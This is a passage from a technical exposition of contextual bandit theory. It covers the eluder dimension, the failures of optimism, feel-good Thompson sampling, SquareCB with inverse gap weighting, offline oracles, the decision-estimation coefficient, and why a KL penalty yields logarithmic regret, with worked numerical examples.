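For linear models, the term $\log N$ becomes about $d\log(1+2T)$, so regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms. With ten features and 100,000 rounds, $d\sqrt{T}$ is about 3,200. Including the logarithms, but not the constants from the proof, raises this to about 47,000, or 0.47 per round. At ten million rounds, the same calculation gives 0.07 per round.

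### Where optimism fails

For any finite class of models, supervised learning needs data in proportion to the logarithm of the class's size, but optimism can need far more. Foster and Rakhlin demonstrate this with two actions, "good" and "bad", and $N$ contexts. The good action always earns 1/2 and the bad one always earns 0, without noise. The class contains this true model and one alternative for each context. Alternative $i$ makes the same predictions as the true model except in context $i$, where it predicts 0 for the good action and 1 for the bad one.

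When context $i$ first appears, rival $i$ fits all past data perfectly, so the highest prediction is 1 for the bad action and 1/2 for the good one. The optimistic learner picks the bad action, which rules out at most one rival and provides no information about the other contexts. With 10,000 contexts that appear once each, the regret is 5,000. A different algorithm, inverse gap weighting, randomises according to predicted shortfalls and reaches the rate $\sqrt{KT\log N}$, which would be about 430 here before constants. Drawing the contexts at random hardly helps, since 10,000 uniform draws contain about 6,300 different contexts and each adds at least 1/2 to the regret. If contexts recur, the learner repeats its mistakes, because one wrong prediction does not raise a rival's squared error above the allowance $\beta^2$.

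The eluder dimension of this class is of order $N$, since each rival can cause a surprise of its own. Other classes have large dimensions for different reasons. If an increasing curve with slopes between $\mu$ and $L$ transforms a linear score, the known upper bound on the dimension is $(L/\mu)^2$ times the linear one. The logistic curve, which turns a score into a probability, flattens quickly towards its ends, so this factor is about 1,400 for scores between −5 and 5. For a single neuron with the ReLU activation, which outputs its score if positive and 0 otherwise, part of the curve is completely flat and the dimension is at least of order $e^d$. The table leaves out constants and logarithms:

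| Function class | Eluder dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $d$ features | at most $d$ | 20 for $d = 20$ |
| Logistic, scores from −5 to 5 | at most $1{,}400\,d$ | 28,000 for $d = 20$ |
| One rival model per context | $N$ | 10,000 for 10,000 contexts |
| Single ReLU neuron | at least $e^d$ | 490 million for $d = 20$ |

A large eluder dimension does not prove that a problem is hard, since Foster and Rakhlin show that a different algorithm does better on the ReLU class. Classes other than linear models and their close relatives can also have a small dimension. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies a version of the dimension that counts disagreements between policies, and this version is small for some classes whose decisions no linear rule with few features can reproduce. These results do not establish that the dimension is small for the neural networks used as reward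 models.

Optimism can also explore too little. Foster and Rakhlin's example has no contexts and 1,024 ordinary actions with rewards between 0 and 1. Ten further actions encode the index of the best ordinary action in binary. Each earns −1 if its digit is one and 0 if its digit is zero, plus noise. A learner that tries each of these ten actions a few times identifies the best action with regret of order 70. The optimistic learner never tries them, because no model predicts a reward above 0 for any of them. It treats the problem as an ordinary bandit with 1,024 actions, and its regret is of order 10,000 over 100,000 rounds. Asking a user a clarifying question might be a similar action, if users rate the question poorly but their replies make later answers much better.

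### Easy problems and the eluder dimension

The eluder dimension affects whether a learner can do better than the worst case on problems that look easy. It doesn't affect worst-case regret when there are few actions, because a learner can achieve $\sqrt{KT\log N}$ regret for any finite class.

One kind of easy problem has a gap, so that in every context the best action beats all others by at least $\Delta$. The bandit bound of $K\ln T/\Delta$ suggests that contextual regret should be about $K\log N/\Delta$. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is impossible in general, because some classes force regret of order $N/\Delta$ on every algorithm. For arbitrary sequences of contexts, they prove that a suitably tuned optimistic algorithm has regret of order

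$$\frac{d_{\mathcal{F}} \log N}{\Delta}$$

up to logarithms of $T$, with $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ in its original form as a count. A matching lower bound contains a weaker variant of the dimension, so some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

With random contexts, the eluder dimension can be far too pessimistic. Suppose detailed answers are better than brief ones only above some unknown prompt length, if at all. An adversary who sends longer and longer prompts can make the learner uncertain again each time, so the eluder dimension grows with the number of possible lengths. When prompts arrive in random order, a few long ones soon resolve the uncertainty for all shorter ones. Foster and colleagues account for this with a disagreement coefficient, which measures how often a randomly drawn context separates the true model from models that are close to it on average. The coefficient is at most four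 times the eluder dimension and can be much smaller. Their algorithm AdaCB achieves logarithmic regret when the coefficient is small and guarantees $\sqrt{KT\log N}$ otherwise. On more than 500 datasets, it typically matched or beat existing methods, particularly on hard datasets with many actions.

Low noise is another way for a problem to be easy. Let $\Lambda$ be the sum of the reward variances over all rounds. In ordinary bandits and with linear rewards, $\Lambda$ can take the place of $T$ in the regret bound, so one might hope for $\sqrt{K\Lambda\log N} + K\log N$ in general. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Variance Shape the Regret in Contextual Bandits?*, rule this out. For any chosen values of $K$ and the eluder dimension, they construct a class on which every algorithm has regret of at least order

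$$\sqrt{\min(K, d_{\mathcal{F}})\,\Lambda} + \min\big(d_{\mathcal{F}}, \sqrt{KT}\big).$$

Their construction has a safe action that earns 1/2 in every context, and one of the other actions may earn 1 in one particular context. To find out, the learner must try every action in every context, and the number of these combinations is the eluder dimension. With ten actions, 100,000 rounds and a dimension of 1,000, the second term is 1,000 even if rewards have no noise, which equals the worst-case rate $\sqrt{KT}$. Automatic checks that grade an answer the same way every time would therefore remove the regret caused by noise, but the learner would still incur regret while searching.

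Jia and colleagues prove a regret bound of $\sqrt{K\Lambda\log N} + d_{\mathcal{F}}\log N$ for a learner that knows each round's variance in advance. This nearly matches the lower bound when $K$ is smaller than the dimension. If the variance may depend on the chosen action, the dimension also appears in the first term. Their upper bound is then of order $d_{\mathcal{F}}\sqrt{\Lambda\log N} + d_{\mathcal{F}}\log N$, and the lower bound is $\sqrt{d_{\mathcal{F}}\Lambda} + d_{\mathcal{F}}$ as long as this sum is below $\sqrt{KT}$.

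### Small costs and the localised dimension

Problems in which the best action almost never fails should also be easier. Suppose the learner receives costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and the best action has mean cost $c^*$. A small-cost bound has a leading term of order $\sqrt{c^* T}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$, so when $c^* = 0.01$ the leading term is ten times smaller. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) show in *Eluder dimension* that the usual analysis can miss this improvement, and they propose a fix. Their bandit setting has no contexts.

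The problem arises in logistic models, which turn a linear score between $-S$ and $S$ into a probability of failure. A very low failure probability requires a score near $-S$, where the probability is about $e^{-S}$ and the logistic curve is almost flat. The curvature constant $\kappa$, the inverse of the smallest slope, is of order $e^S$, about 150 for $S = 5$ and 22,000 for $S = 10$. In the flat region, models with very different weights make nearly the same predictions on past actions but may disagree sharply on a new one. The global eluder dimension counts all such disagreements and can grow exponentially with $S$. The regret bound multiplies this dimension by $c^* \approx e^{-S}$ under the square root, so the growth can cancel the whole benefit of a small $c^*$.

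Bakhtiari and colleagues prove the exponential growth, but with weak constants. Their lower bound exceeds the number of features only when $S$ is above about 290, far outside any plausible range. The bound shows that the problem exists in principle, but not how bad it is at $S = 5$.

The localised dimension fixes this by counting only surprises from models close to the truth. It uses excess loss, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the true model. A surprise requires a model whose total excess loss is at most $\omega$ on past actions but whose excess loss on the next action is more than $\omega$. The global dimension allows any $\omega$ above a minimum scale $\varepsilon$, while the localised one also caps $\omega$ at some $\sigma$. For logistic models with $\sigma$ up to $1/(4\kappa)$, the localised dimension is at most of order $d\log(1 + S^2/\varepsilon)$, much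 like that of a linear model.

The algorithm is again optimistic, but it builds its confidence set with logarithmic loss, because squared loss cannot yield small-cost bounds. Up to logarithms of $T$, the leading term of the regret bound is of order $d\sqrt{S c^* T}$ and does not contain $\kappa$. The factor $e^S$ appears instead in a second term that grows only logarithmically with $T$. This term comes from the early rounds, before the learner has excluded the models far from the truth.

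With ten features, $S = 5$ and a best cost of $e^{-5}$, the second term is about 660,000, ignoring constants and logarithms of $T$, and the leading term overtakes it only after about $10^{11}$ rounds. Localising therefore corrects the long-run growth rate of regret but does not make the bound useful at ordinary horizons. The constant $\kappa$ also matters in the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which uses the same logistic curve.

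### Feel-good Thompson sampling

Optimistic algorithms must find the most favourable model in the confidence set, which is a hard optimisation problem for most classes. Thompson sampling instead draws one model at random, giving more probability to models that fit the data, and picks the action that looks best under that model. But it can explore too little. Two models may agree on the actions the learner usually takes and differ only on one it has not tried. If most of the probability lies on models that underrate this action, the learner rarely tries it and so rarely collects the data that would correct the error.

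Zhang proposed a remedy in 2022, called feel-good Thompson sampling, which favours models that predict a high best reward. In one version, the learner draws $f$ in round $t$ with probability proportional to

$$p_0(f)\, \exp\Big( -\alpha \sum_{i<t} (r_i - f(x_i,a_i))^2 + \nu \max_a f(x_t,a) \Big),$$

where $p_0$ is a prior distribution over models and $\alpha$ and $\nu$ are positive weights. Another version adds up the maximum over past contexts instead of using the current one. Suppose one model predicts a best reward of 0.9 in the current context, all others predict 0.5, and plain Thompson sampling would draw the optimistic model 1% of the time. With $\nu = 10$ the chance rises to 36%. If the prediction is wrong, the observed rewards soon increase the model's squared error and reduce its chance again.

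Until recently, the regret bounds for both versions held only in expectation, which leaves open how bad an unlucky run can be. The obvious conversion to high probability divides the expected regret by the allowed failure probability $\delta$. With ten features, 100,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, it turns an expected regret of order 3,200 into 320,000, more than the number of rounds. In October 2026, Li, Zhao and Gu (2026), in *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling*, proved that for linear rewards both versions satisfy

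$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = O\big( d\sqrt{T}\,\log(2T) + \sqrt{T}\,\log(1/\delta) \big)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the same example, guarding against unlucky runs now adds only about 1,500, leaving out constants. The proof bounds the expected exponential of the loss instead of the loss itself, so that a failure probability of $\delta$ costs $\log(1/\delta)$ instead of $1/\delta$. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model contributed some of the proof ideas.

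For general classes, a decoupling coefficient replaces the eluder dimension. In the version of the algorithm that uses the current context, this coefficient measures how much the sampled models can overestimate the rewards of the chosen actions, relative to their squared errors on past data. The $\log N$ term becomes $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the prior probability of the set of models very close to $f^*$. For a uniform prior over $N$ models, this is at most $\log N$.

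The linear bound requires strong optimism, with $\nu$ of order $\sqrt{T}$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ when the bonus uses the current context. At 100,000 rounds, $\nu$ could be around 300. Assuming equal prior weight, a model that predicts a best reward 0.4 higher than its rival's is then more likely to be sampled until its total squared error exceeds the rival's by about 240. Sampling with these values is not much more cautious than UCB and has the same weaknesses. In the example with one rival model per context, the decoupling coefficient is at least $4N$ once there are $N$ rounds, so the guarantee again depends on $N$ rather than $\log N$. In the binary-code example, every model in the class ranks some ordinary action first, so a learner that acts greedily on a sampled model never plays the informative actions either.

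## Turning regression into exploration

For some function classes, an optimistic learner makes a new mistake in almost every context. SquareCB, the algorithm of *Beyond UCB*, needs only one predicted reward per action, which a regression method supplies. A fixed formula turns these predictions into the probabilities of choosing each action. Under realizability, this gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log N}$ for every class of $N$ reward models, however large its eluder dimension.

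### Online regression oracles

A regression oracle is a supervised learning routine that predicts rewards and that the bandit algorithm treats as a black box. An online oracle updates in every round. It produces a reward model $\hat f_t$ from the earlier data, the learner picks an action $a_t$, and the oracle then receives the reward $r_t$. Write $S_t(f)$ for the total squared error of a model $f$ over the first $t$ rounds, and $\hat S_t$ for that of the oracle's own predictions. The oracle's squared-loss regret is the amount by which $\hat S_T$ exceeds the total of the best model in the class, and the oracle has to guarantee a bound $R_{\mathrm{sq}}(T)$ on it:

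$$\hat S_T - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} S_T(f) \le R_{\mathrm{sq}}(T).$$

The guarantee must hold for every sequence of contexts and actions, even one that depends on the oracle's earlier predictions. For a finite class of $N$ models, a simple method achieves this by giving each model $f$ a weight proportional to $e^{-S_{t-1}(f)/2}$ in round $t$ and predicting the weighted average. Its squared-loss regret is at most $2\ln N$, or about 28 for a million models, however many rounds there are. For linear rewards with $d$ features, an online version of least squares achieves $d\ln(T/d)$, or about 92 for ten features and 100,000 rounds.

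Under realizability, the true reward function $f^*$ is one of the models the oracle's regret is measured against. Subtracting the squared prediction error of $f^*$ from that of $\hat f_t$ leaves, on average over the reward noise, $(\hat f_t(x_t,a_t) - f^*(x_t,a_t))^2$. The expected sum of these squared estimation errors is therefore at most $R_{\mathrm{sq}}(T)$. Each term measures the error on the pair the learner is about to try, whereas a least-squares confidence set limits errors only on pairs it has already tried.

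Greedy choice can fail even with an accurate oracle, because the oracle's total error includes only predictions for actions the learner tries. The learner has to try every action often enough for mistakes that cause high regret to add to that total.

### Inverse gap weighting

Let $b$ be the action with the highest predicted reward in the current context. Inverse gap weighting gives every other action the probability

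$$p(a) = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,(\hat f(b) - \hat f(a))}$$

and gives $b$ whatever probability remains. Foster and Rakhlin trace the formula to work by Abe and Long in 1999, who used it for linear rewards.

Suppose a system has three candidate answers with predicted rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and $\gamma = 20$. The answer at 0.7 gets probability $1/(3 + 20 \times 0.1) = 0.20$, the one at 0.4 gets $1/(3 + 20 \times 0.4) = 0.09$, and the favourite keeps 0.71. A larger $\gamma$ means less exploration:

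| $\gamma$ | Answer at 0.8 | Answer at 0.7 | Answer at 0.4 | Loss per round if the predictions are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.137 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.056 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

### Why prediction errors limit regret

Write $a^*$ for the truly best action in the current context. For any predictions $\hat f$ and any true rewards $f^*$, inverse gap weighting ensures

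$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[f^*(a^*) - f^*(a)\big] \le \frac{2K}{\gamma} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[(\hat f(a) - f^*(a))^2\big].$$

The left side is the expected regret of the round. To prove the inequality, split the shortfall of an action $a$ into three parts:

$$\big[\hat f(b) - \hat f(a)\big] + \big[\hat f(a) - f^*(a)\big] + \big[f^*(a^*) - \hat f(b)\big].$$

1. The first bracket is the loss from exploring if the predictions are right. An action with predicted gap $u$ contributes $u/(K + \gamma u)$, which is less than $1/\gamma$, so all the alternatives together contribute at most $(K-1)/\gamma$.
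2. The second bracket is the prediction error on the action played. Any number $e$ satisfies $e \le \frac{1}{2\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{2}e^2$, so the average error is at most $\frac{1}{2\gamma}$ plus $\frac{\gamma}{2}$ times the expected squared error.
3. The third bracket equals the amount $e$ by which the oracle underrates $a^*$, minus the predicted gap $u$ of $a^*$. Since the learner may rarely play $a^*$, the proof weights the squared error by $p(a^*)$ and uses $e \le \frac{\gamma}{2}p(a^*)e^2 + \frac{1}{2\gamma p(a^*)}$. If $a^*$ is not the favourite, then $1/p(a^*) = K + \gamma u$, so the last term is $\frac{K}{2\gamma} + \frac{u}{2}$. Subtracting $u$ leaves at most $\frac{K}{2\gamma}$. If $a^*$ is the favourite, then $u = 0$ and $p(a^*) \ge 1/K$, which gives the same bound.

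The three parts add up to at most $\frac{3K}{2\gamma}$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected squared error. Step 3 shows why the formula has this form. An error on a rarely played action is hard to detect, but an action is rarely played only if its predicted gap is large, and that gap offsets the difficulty.

Suppose the answer predicted at 0.4 in the example is really worth 0.9 and the other two predictions are right. The learner then loses 0.11 per round on average. It shows the underrated answer in 9% of rounds, and each time the prediction is off by 0.5, so the expected squared error is 0.023 per round. With a million models, the oracle's expected total squared error is at most 28, so it could repeat this mistake for only about 1,200 rounds.

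### The regret of SquareCB

Adding up the inequality over all rounds gives expected regret of at most

$$\frac{2KT}{\gamma} + \gamma\,R_{\mathrm{sq}}(T).$$

The two terms are equal at $\gamma = \sqrt{2KT/R_{\mathrm{sq}}(T)}$, where the bound becomes $2\sqrt{2KT\,R_{\mathrm{sq}}(T)}$. For a finite class with $R_{\mathrm{sq}}(T) = 2\ln N$, this is $4\sqrt{KT\ln N}$. With ten actions, a million models and 100,000 rounds, $\gamma$ is about 270 and the bound is about 15,000, or 0.15 per round.

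A greedy learner that picks a random action in a fixed fraction of rounds can use the same oracle. Foster and Rakhlin show that this learner's regret is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}(\log N)^{1/3}$. In the example, that is about 11,000 before constants, compared with 3,700 for SquareCB. Uniform exploration tries each action in about 1.1% of rounds, regardless of its prediction. SquareCB tries an action predicted to be 0.01 below the best in about 8% of rounds and one predicted to be 0.5 below in 0.7%.

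The bound does not include an eluder dimension because the central inequality applies to each round separately. It uses only the $K$ predictions and the $K$ true rewards in the current context, and it would hold even if an adversary chose new true rewards in every round. The function class affects the bound only through $R_{\mathrm{sq}}(T)$. In the class with one rival model per context, for example, the average prediction hardly changes when a new context appears, because each rival has about one ten-thousandth of the weight. SquareCB plays the bad action in about 4% of rounds, so its regret over 10,000 contexts is about 200, compared with 5,000 for the optimistic learner.

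The same argument works for adversarial contexts. The inequality holds in every context and the oracle's guarantee covers every sequence of contexts, so the proof works even if future contexts don't resemble past ones. It does require realizability, and a misspecified class adds a term to the regret bound that grows linearly with $T$.

SquareCB needs little computation beyond the regression, which has helped it spread. The open-source library Vowpal Wabbit, the engine behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer, includes SquareCB. Foster and Rakhlin also list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the companies with documented uses of SquareCB or its weighting rule.

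### Rates for richer function classes

For an infinite class, the best rate depends on how quickly the covering number grows as the required precision becomes finer. Suppose covering the class to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\exp(\varepsilon^{-p})$ functions. Running the algorithm on such a cover costs about $\varepsilon T$ for the approximation and about $\sqrt{T\varepsilon^{-p}}$ for learning. The two are equal at $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(2+p)}$, which gives regret of order

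$$T^{\frac{1+p}{2+p}}.$$

*Beyond UCB* proves that SquareCB achieves this rate with a suitable oracle, and that no algorithm can improve the exponent in general. The theorems assume random contexts and a separate function from the same base class for each action. The table ignores constants and logarithms, and "Lipschitz" means that the reward changes by at most the distance between contexts:

| Function class | $p$ | Regret | Rounds until the average regret is 0.01 |
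|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, few features | near 0 | $T^{1/2}$ | $10^4$ |
| Lipschitz, contexts with 1 coordinate | 1 | $T^{2/3}$ | $10^6$ |
| Neural networks with bounded weight norms | 2 | $T^{3/4}$ | $10^8$ |
| Lipschitz, contexts with 10 coordinates | 10 | $T^{11/12}$ | $10^{24}$ |

Smoothness can make up for dimension. If the reward function has $\beta$ orders of smoothness, $p$ is the number of coordinates divided by $\beta$, so a problem with ten coordinates and ten orders of smoothness is no harder than a problem with one coordinate and one order.

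The $T^{3/4}$ rate also applies to linear models with very many features. Online gradient descent has squared-loss regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ regardless of the number of features, and SquareCB turns this into regret of order $\sqrt{K}\,T^{3/4}$. Ignoring logarithms, this is lower than the usual $\sqrt{dKT}$ when there are more than $\sqrt{T}$ features, or about 320 for 100,000 rounds. Each update also takes time proportional to $d$, rather than $d^2$ as in LinUCB.

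### Offline oracles

Far fewer classes have efficient online regression methods with optimal guarantees than have ordinary regression methods. An offline regression oracle only has to solve the ordinary problem. It takes $n$ independent examples, collected under one fixed policy, and returns a model with small expected squared error on a new example from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, least squares on a finite class has error of order $\log(N/\delta)/n$.

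When contexts are random, an offline oracle is enough for optimal regret. Simchi-Levi and Xu proved this with their algorithm FALCON, answering a question open since 2012. FALCON divides the run into epochs, each about twice as long as the one before. At the start of each epoch, it fits a model to the previous epoch's data and applies inverse gap weighting to that model until the epoch ends. The parameter $\gamma$ rises from one epoch to the next as the models improve. Over 100,000 rounds, FALCON fits about 17 models, while SquareCB updates its oracle every round.

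The proof is harder than for SquareCB because a model fitted to the last epoch is accurate for the actions that the old policy took, but the new policy takes different ones. Inverse gap weighting limits this error. It keeps $1/p(a)$ to at most $K$ plus $\gamma$ times the predicted gap, so only actions that looked bad in the last epoch have little data. Since each model determines the data for the next one, the proof also has to track errors across all epochs.

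The better choice of oracle depends mostly on the contexts. The offline oracle suits a system where the mix of prompts is stable and each refit requires an expensive training run. If users change their prompts in response to the system, only the online guarantee applies in full.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Inverse gap weighting treats the $K$ actions as unrelated. The decision-estimation coefficient extends the same trade between regret and information to any set of actions. For a class $\mathcal{F}$ of possible reward functions in the current context and a prediction $\hat f$, it is

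$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{F}, \hat f) = \min_{p}\, \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\Big[\max_{a'} f(a') - f(a) - \gamma\,(f(a) - \hat f(a))^2\Big].$$

The learner chooses the probabilities $p$, and an adversary then chooses the true rewards $f$. The learner tries to minimise its regret minus a term for squared prediction error, which is subtracted because the oracle can correct errors that show up in the data. If the coefficient is at most $c$ for every context and prediction, a learner that plays the minimising $p$ has expected regret of at most $cT + \gamma R_{\mathrm{sq}}(T)$, by the same summation as for SquareCB.

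For $K$ unrelated actions, Foster and Rakhlin calculate the coefficient exactly:

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma = \frac{K-1}{4\gamma}.$$

Suppose the adversary wants action $a$ to be the best one. Its most damaging choice of rewards costs the learner

$$\hat f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim p}[\hat f(a')] + \frac{1}{4\gamma p(a)} - \frac{1}{4\gamma}.$$

The learner does best to make this quantity equal for every $a$, so that the adversary gains nothing by choosing one action over another. This requires $1/p(a)$ to increase linearly with the predicted gap, which is inverse gap weighting with a slightly different normalisation. When we average the quantity over $a$ drawn from $p$, the predictions cancel, leaving $K/(4\gamma) - 1/(4\gamma)$.

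Structure can make the coefficient much smaller. For linear rewards with $d$ features, it is of order $d/\gamma$, however many actions there are. In the example where ten low-reward actions encode the index of the best of 1,024 ordinary ones, it is of order $10/\gamma$, and a good strategy mostly plays the predicted best action and spreads a probability of about $20/\gamma$ over the ten informative actions. Foster and Rakhlin also use the coefficient to prove lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm, which match the upper bounds except for the estimation error term.

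### Larger action sets with offline oracles

The decision-estimation coefficient relies on an online oracle, because its credit term is the error of the current prediction on newly chosen actions. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, replace this term so that offline regression also works for large action sets. Their algorithm, OE2D, uses a coverage coefficient,

$$C(p,q) = \sup_{f,g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}[f(a) - g(a)]\big)^2}{\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[(f(a) - g(a))^2\big]},$$

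where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. The coefficient is small when data collected with probabilities $p$ determine the average reward under other probabilities $q$. For unrelated actions, the coefficient of a single action $a$ is at most $1/p(a)$. With linear rewards it can be small even for an action the learner never plays. If half the responses are pure explanation, with features $(1,0)$, and half are pure code, with features $(0,1)$, the coefficient of the mixture $(0.6, 0.8)$ is at most 2.

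In each context, OE2D scores each $p$ by the largest value, over all $q$ in the benchmark, of its predicted shortfall against $q$ plus $C(p,q)/\gamma$. It then chooses the $p$ with the lowest score. For more complicated classes, it can replace $C$ with a simpler upper bound. If the lowest score is of order $D/\gamma$ in every context, regret is of order $\sqrt{DT\log N}$ up to logarithmic factors. When the actions are unrelated, $D = K$ and the algorithm reduces to FALCON.

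The benchmark can also be made easier. Smoothed regret compares the learner with policies that must spread their probability over at least a fraction $h$ of the actions, so with $h = 0.01$ the standard is the average reward of the best 1% of actions. In this case $D = 1/h$. The table shows $\sqrt{DT\ln N}$ for 10,000 actions, a million rounds and a million models:

| Assumption or benchmark | $D$ | Regret before constants |
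|---|---|---|
| Unrelated actions | 10,000 | 370,000 |
| Smoothed benchmark, $h = 0.01$ | 100 | 37,000 |
| Linear rewards, 20 features | 20 | 17,000 |
| Logistic rewards, 20 features, scores from −5 to 5 | 28,000 | 620,000 |

The logistic bound is worse than the bound for unrelated actions because $D$, like the eluder dimension of this class, contains a factor of about 1,400. Assuming structure therefore does not always improve the guarantee.

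OE2D still needs only a few fits. If the horizon of 100,000 rounds is known in advance, the paper's schedule fits a model four times, after about 630, 11,000, 47,000 and 97,000 rounds. The analysis also covers an adversary who falsifies up to $C_0$ rewards, in which case regret is of order $\sqrt{DT(C_0 + \log(N/\delta))}$. With ten unrelated actions, 100,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, a thousand false ratings, only 1% of the data, raise this expression from about 4,300 to 32,000.

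### Choosing several items at once

A different kind of structure arises when an action is a set of items, such as the results on a search page. With 100 items and room for five, there are about 75 million possible sets. If the learner sees a separate reward for each item it shows and the total reward is their sum, it only has to learn about 100 items. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation*, prove that for $K$ items and sets of at most $m$, the best achievable regret is of order

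$$\sqrt{mKT\log N}$$

up to logarithms. The upper bound holds for every finite class of reward models and arbitrary contexts, and the lower bound matches it in all four quantities. The hard examples in the lower bound have item rewards that depend on one another, and the paper conjectures that independent rewards may allow a better rate.

The algorithm, published in July 2026, never lists the sets. It chooses the probability $\bar p(a)$ with which each item appears by maximising

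$$\sum_{a} \bar p(a)\hat f(a) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{a} \ln \bar p(a)$$

over all values that some random choice of sets can produce. It then draws a set with these probabilities. The logarithm keeps every item's probability above zero. For sets of one item, the solution is again a form of inverse gap weighting.

Separate feedback for each item lowers the regret bound. If the learner instead adds up the rewards of a set and applies the linear version of SquareCB to the totals, the bound becomes $m\sqrt{KT\log N}$. With 100 items, sets of five, a million models and 100,000 rounds, that is about 59,000, compared with 26,000 with separate feedback. In experiments on two public web-search datasets, with boosted decision trees as the oracle, the new algorithm, which uses the separate rewards, earned the highest final average reward of the online methods, and the version that learns from totals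 earned the lowest.

### The dependence on the number of actions

Each of these improvements requires some known relation between actions, or a weaker benchmark. A better oracle alone cannot remove the factor of $\sqrt{K}$. *Beyond UCB* shows this with the ordinary bandit problem, where an oracle can achieve squared-loss regret of $\log K$ but every algorithm still has worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Inverse gap weighting also needs a separate prediction for every action, so its computing time grows with $K$.

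For a million models and a million rounds, $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$ exceeds the number of rounds once there are more than about 72,000 unrelated actions. A language model has far more possible responses than that.

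## Why a KL penalty lowers regret from √T to log T

Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually penalise departures from the reference policy because, as Zhao and colleagues note, training without the penalty can be unstable and damage the model's existing abilities. The penalty changes which policy is best. Regret measured against this new best policy can grow like the logarithm of $T$, even without clear gaps between actions.

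### The objective and its optimum

In a context $x$, the KL-regularised value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[f^*(x,a)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a|x) \ln \frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if $\pi$ uses an action that the reference policy never takes. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Here $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest $J$, and KL-regularised regret is the sum of $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)$ over rounds, averaged over contexts.

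For any reward function $f$, the Gibbs policy reweights the reference policy:

$$\pi_f(a|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)\,e^{\eta f(x,a)}}{Z_f(x)}, \qquad Z_f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\eta f(x,a)}\big].$$

Take the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_f$ and average it over actions drawn from $\pi$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[f(x,a)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln Z_f(x) - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_f).$$

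The left side is the objective for reward $f$. On the right, only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes only at $\pi = \pi_f$, so the Gibbs policy is the unique optimum. With the true reward $f^*$ in place of $f$, the same line gives the regret of a round exactly:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Suppose a prompt has two candidate answers with rewards 0.6 and 0.4, the reference policy shows each half the time, and $\eta = 2$. The optimal policy shows the better answer with probability 0.599 and has a value, meaning reward minus the KL penalty, of 0.510. Always showing the better answer earns a reward of 0.6 but incurs a penalty of $\ln 2/2 = 0.347$, so its value is only 0.253. The reference policy ignores quality but incurs no penalty, so with a penalty this strong its value is higher, at 0.500.

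Suppose the learner overestimates the gap between the answers as 0.3 instead of 0.2. It then shows the better answer with probability 0.646. This policy has a KL divergence of 0.0047 from the optimal policy, so the loss is about 0.0023. That is small in absolute terms but almost a quarter of the 0.0099 that the optimal policy gains over the reference policy.

### A quadratic loss

Write $e = \hat f - f^*$ for the error in the estimated rewards, and let $\pi_\lambda$ be the Gibbs policy for the reward $f^* + \lambda e$. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, this policy moves from the optimal one to the learner's. Along the way, the best achievable value is

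$$\Lambda(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\eta} \ln \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\eta (f^* + \lambda e)}\big].$$

Its first derivative is the mean of $e$ under $\pi_\lambda$, and its second derivative is $\eta$ times the variance. The optimal policy has value $\Lambda(0)$. The learner's policy has value $\Lambda(1) - \Lambda'(1)$, since $\Lambda(1)$ is its value under the estimated rewards and $\Lambda'(1)$ is how much those rewards overstate the truth on average. Integration by parts then turns the difference into

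$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) = \eta \int_0^1 \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi_\lambda}(e)\, d\lambda \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{2}\, \mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi_t}(e).$$

The approximation holds when $\eta$ times the error is small, because the policies along the path are then nearly the same. In the example, $\eta/2$ is 1 and the variance is $0.646 \times 0.354 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0023$, so their product matches the exact loss. An error that is the same for every action has no effect because it leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) derives a closely related formula with a single intermediate policy in place of the integral.

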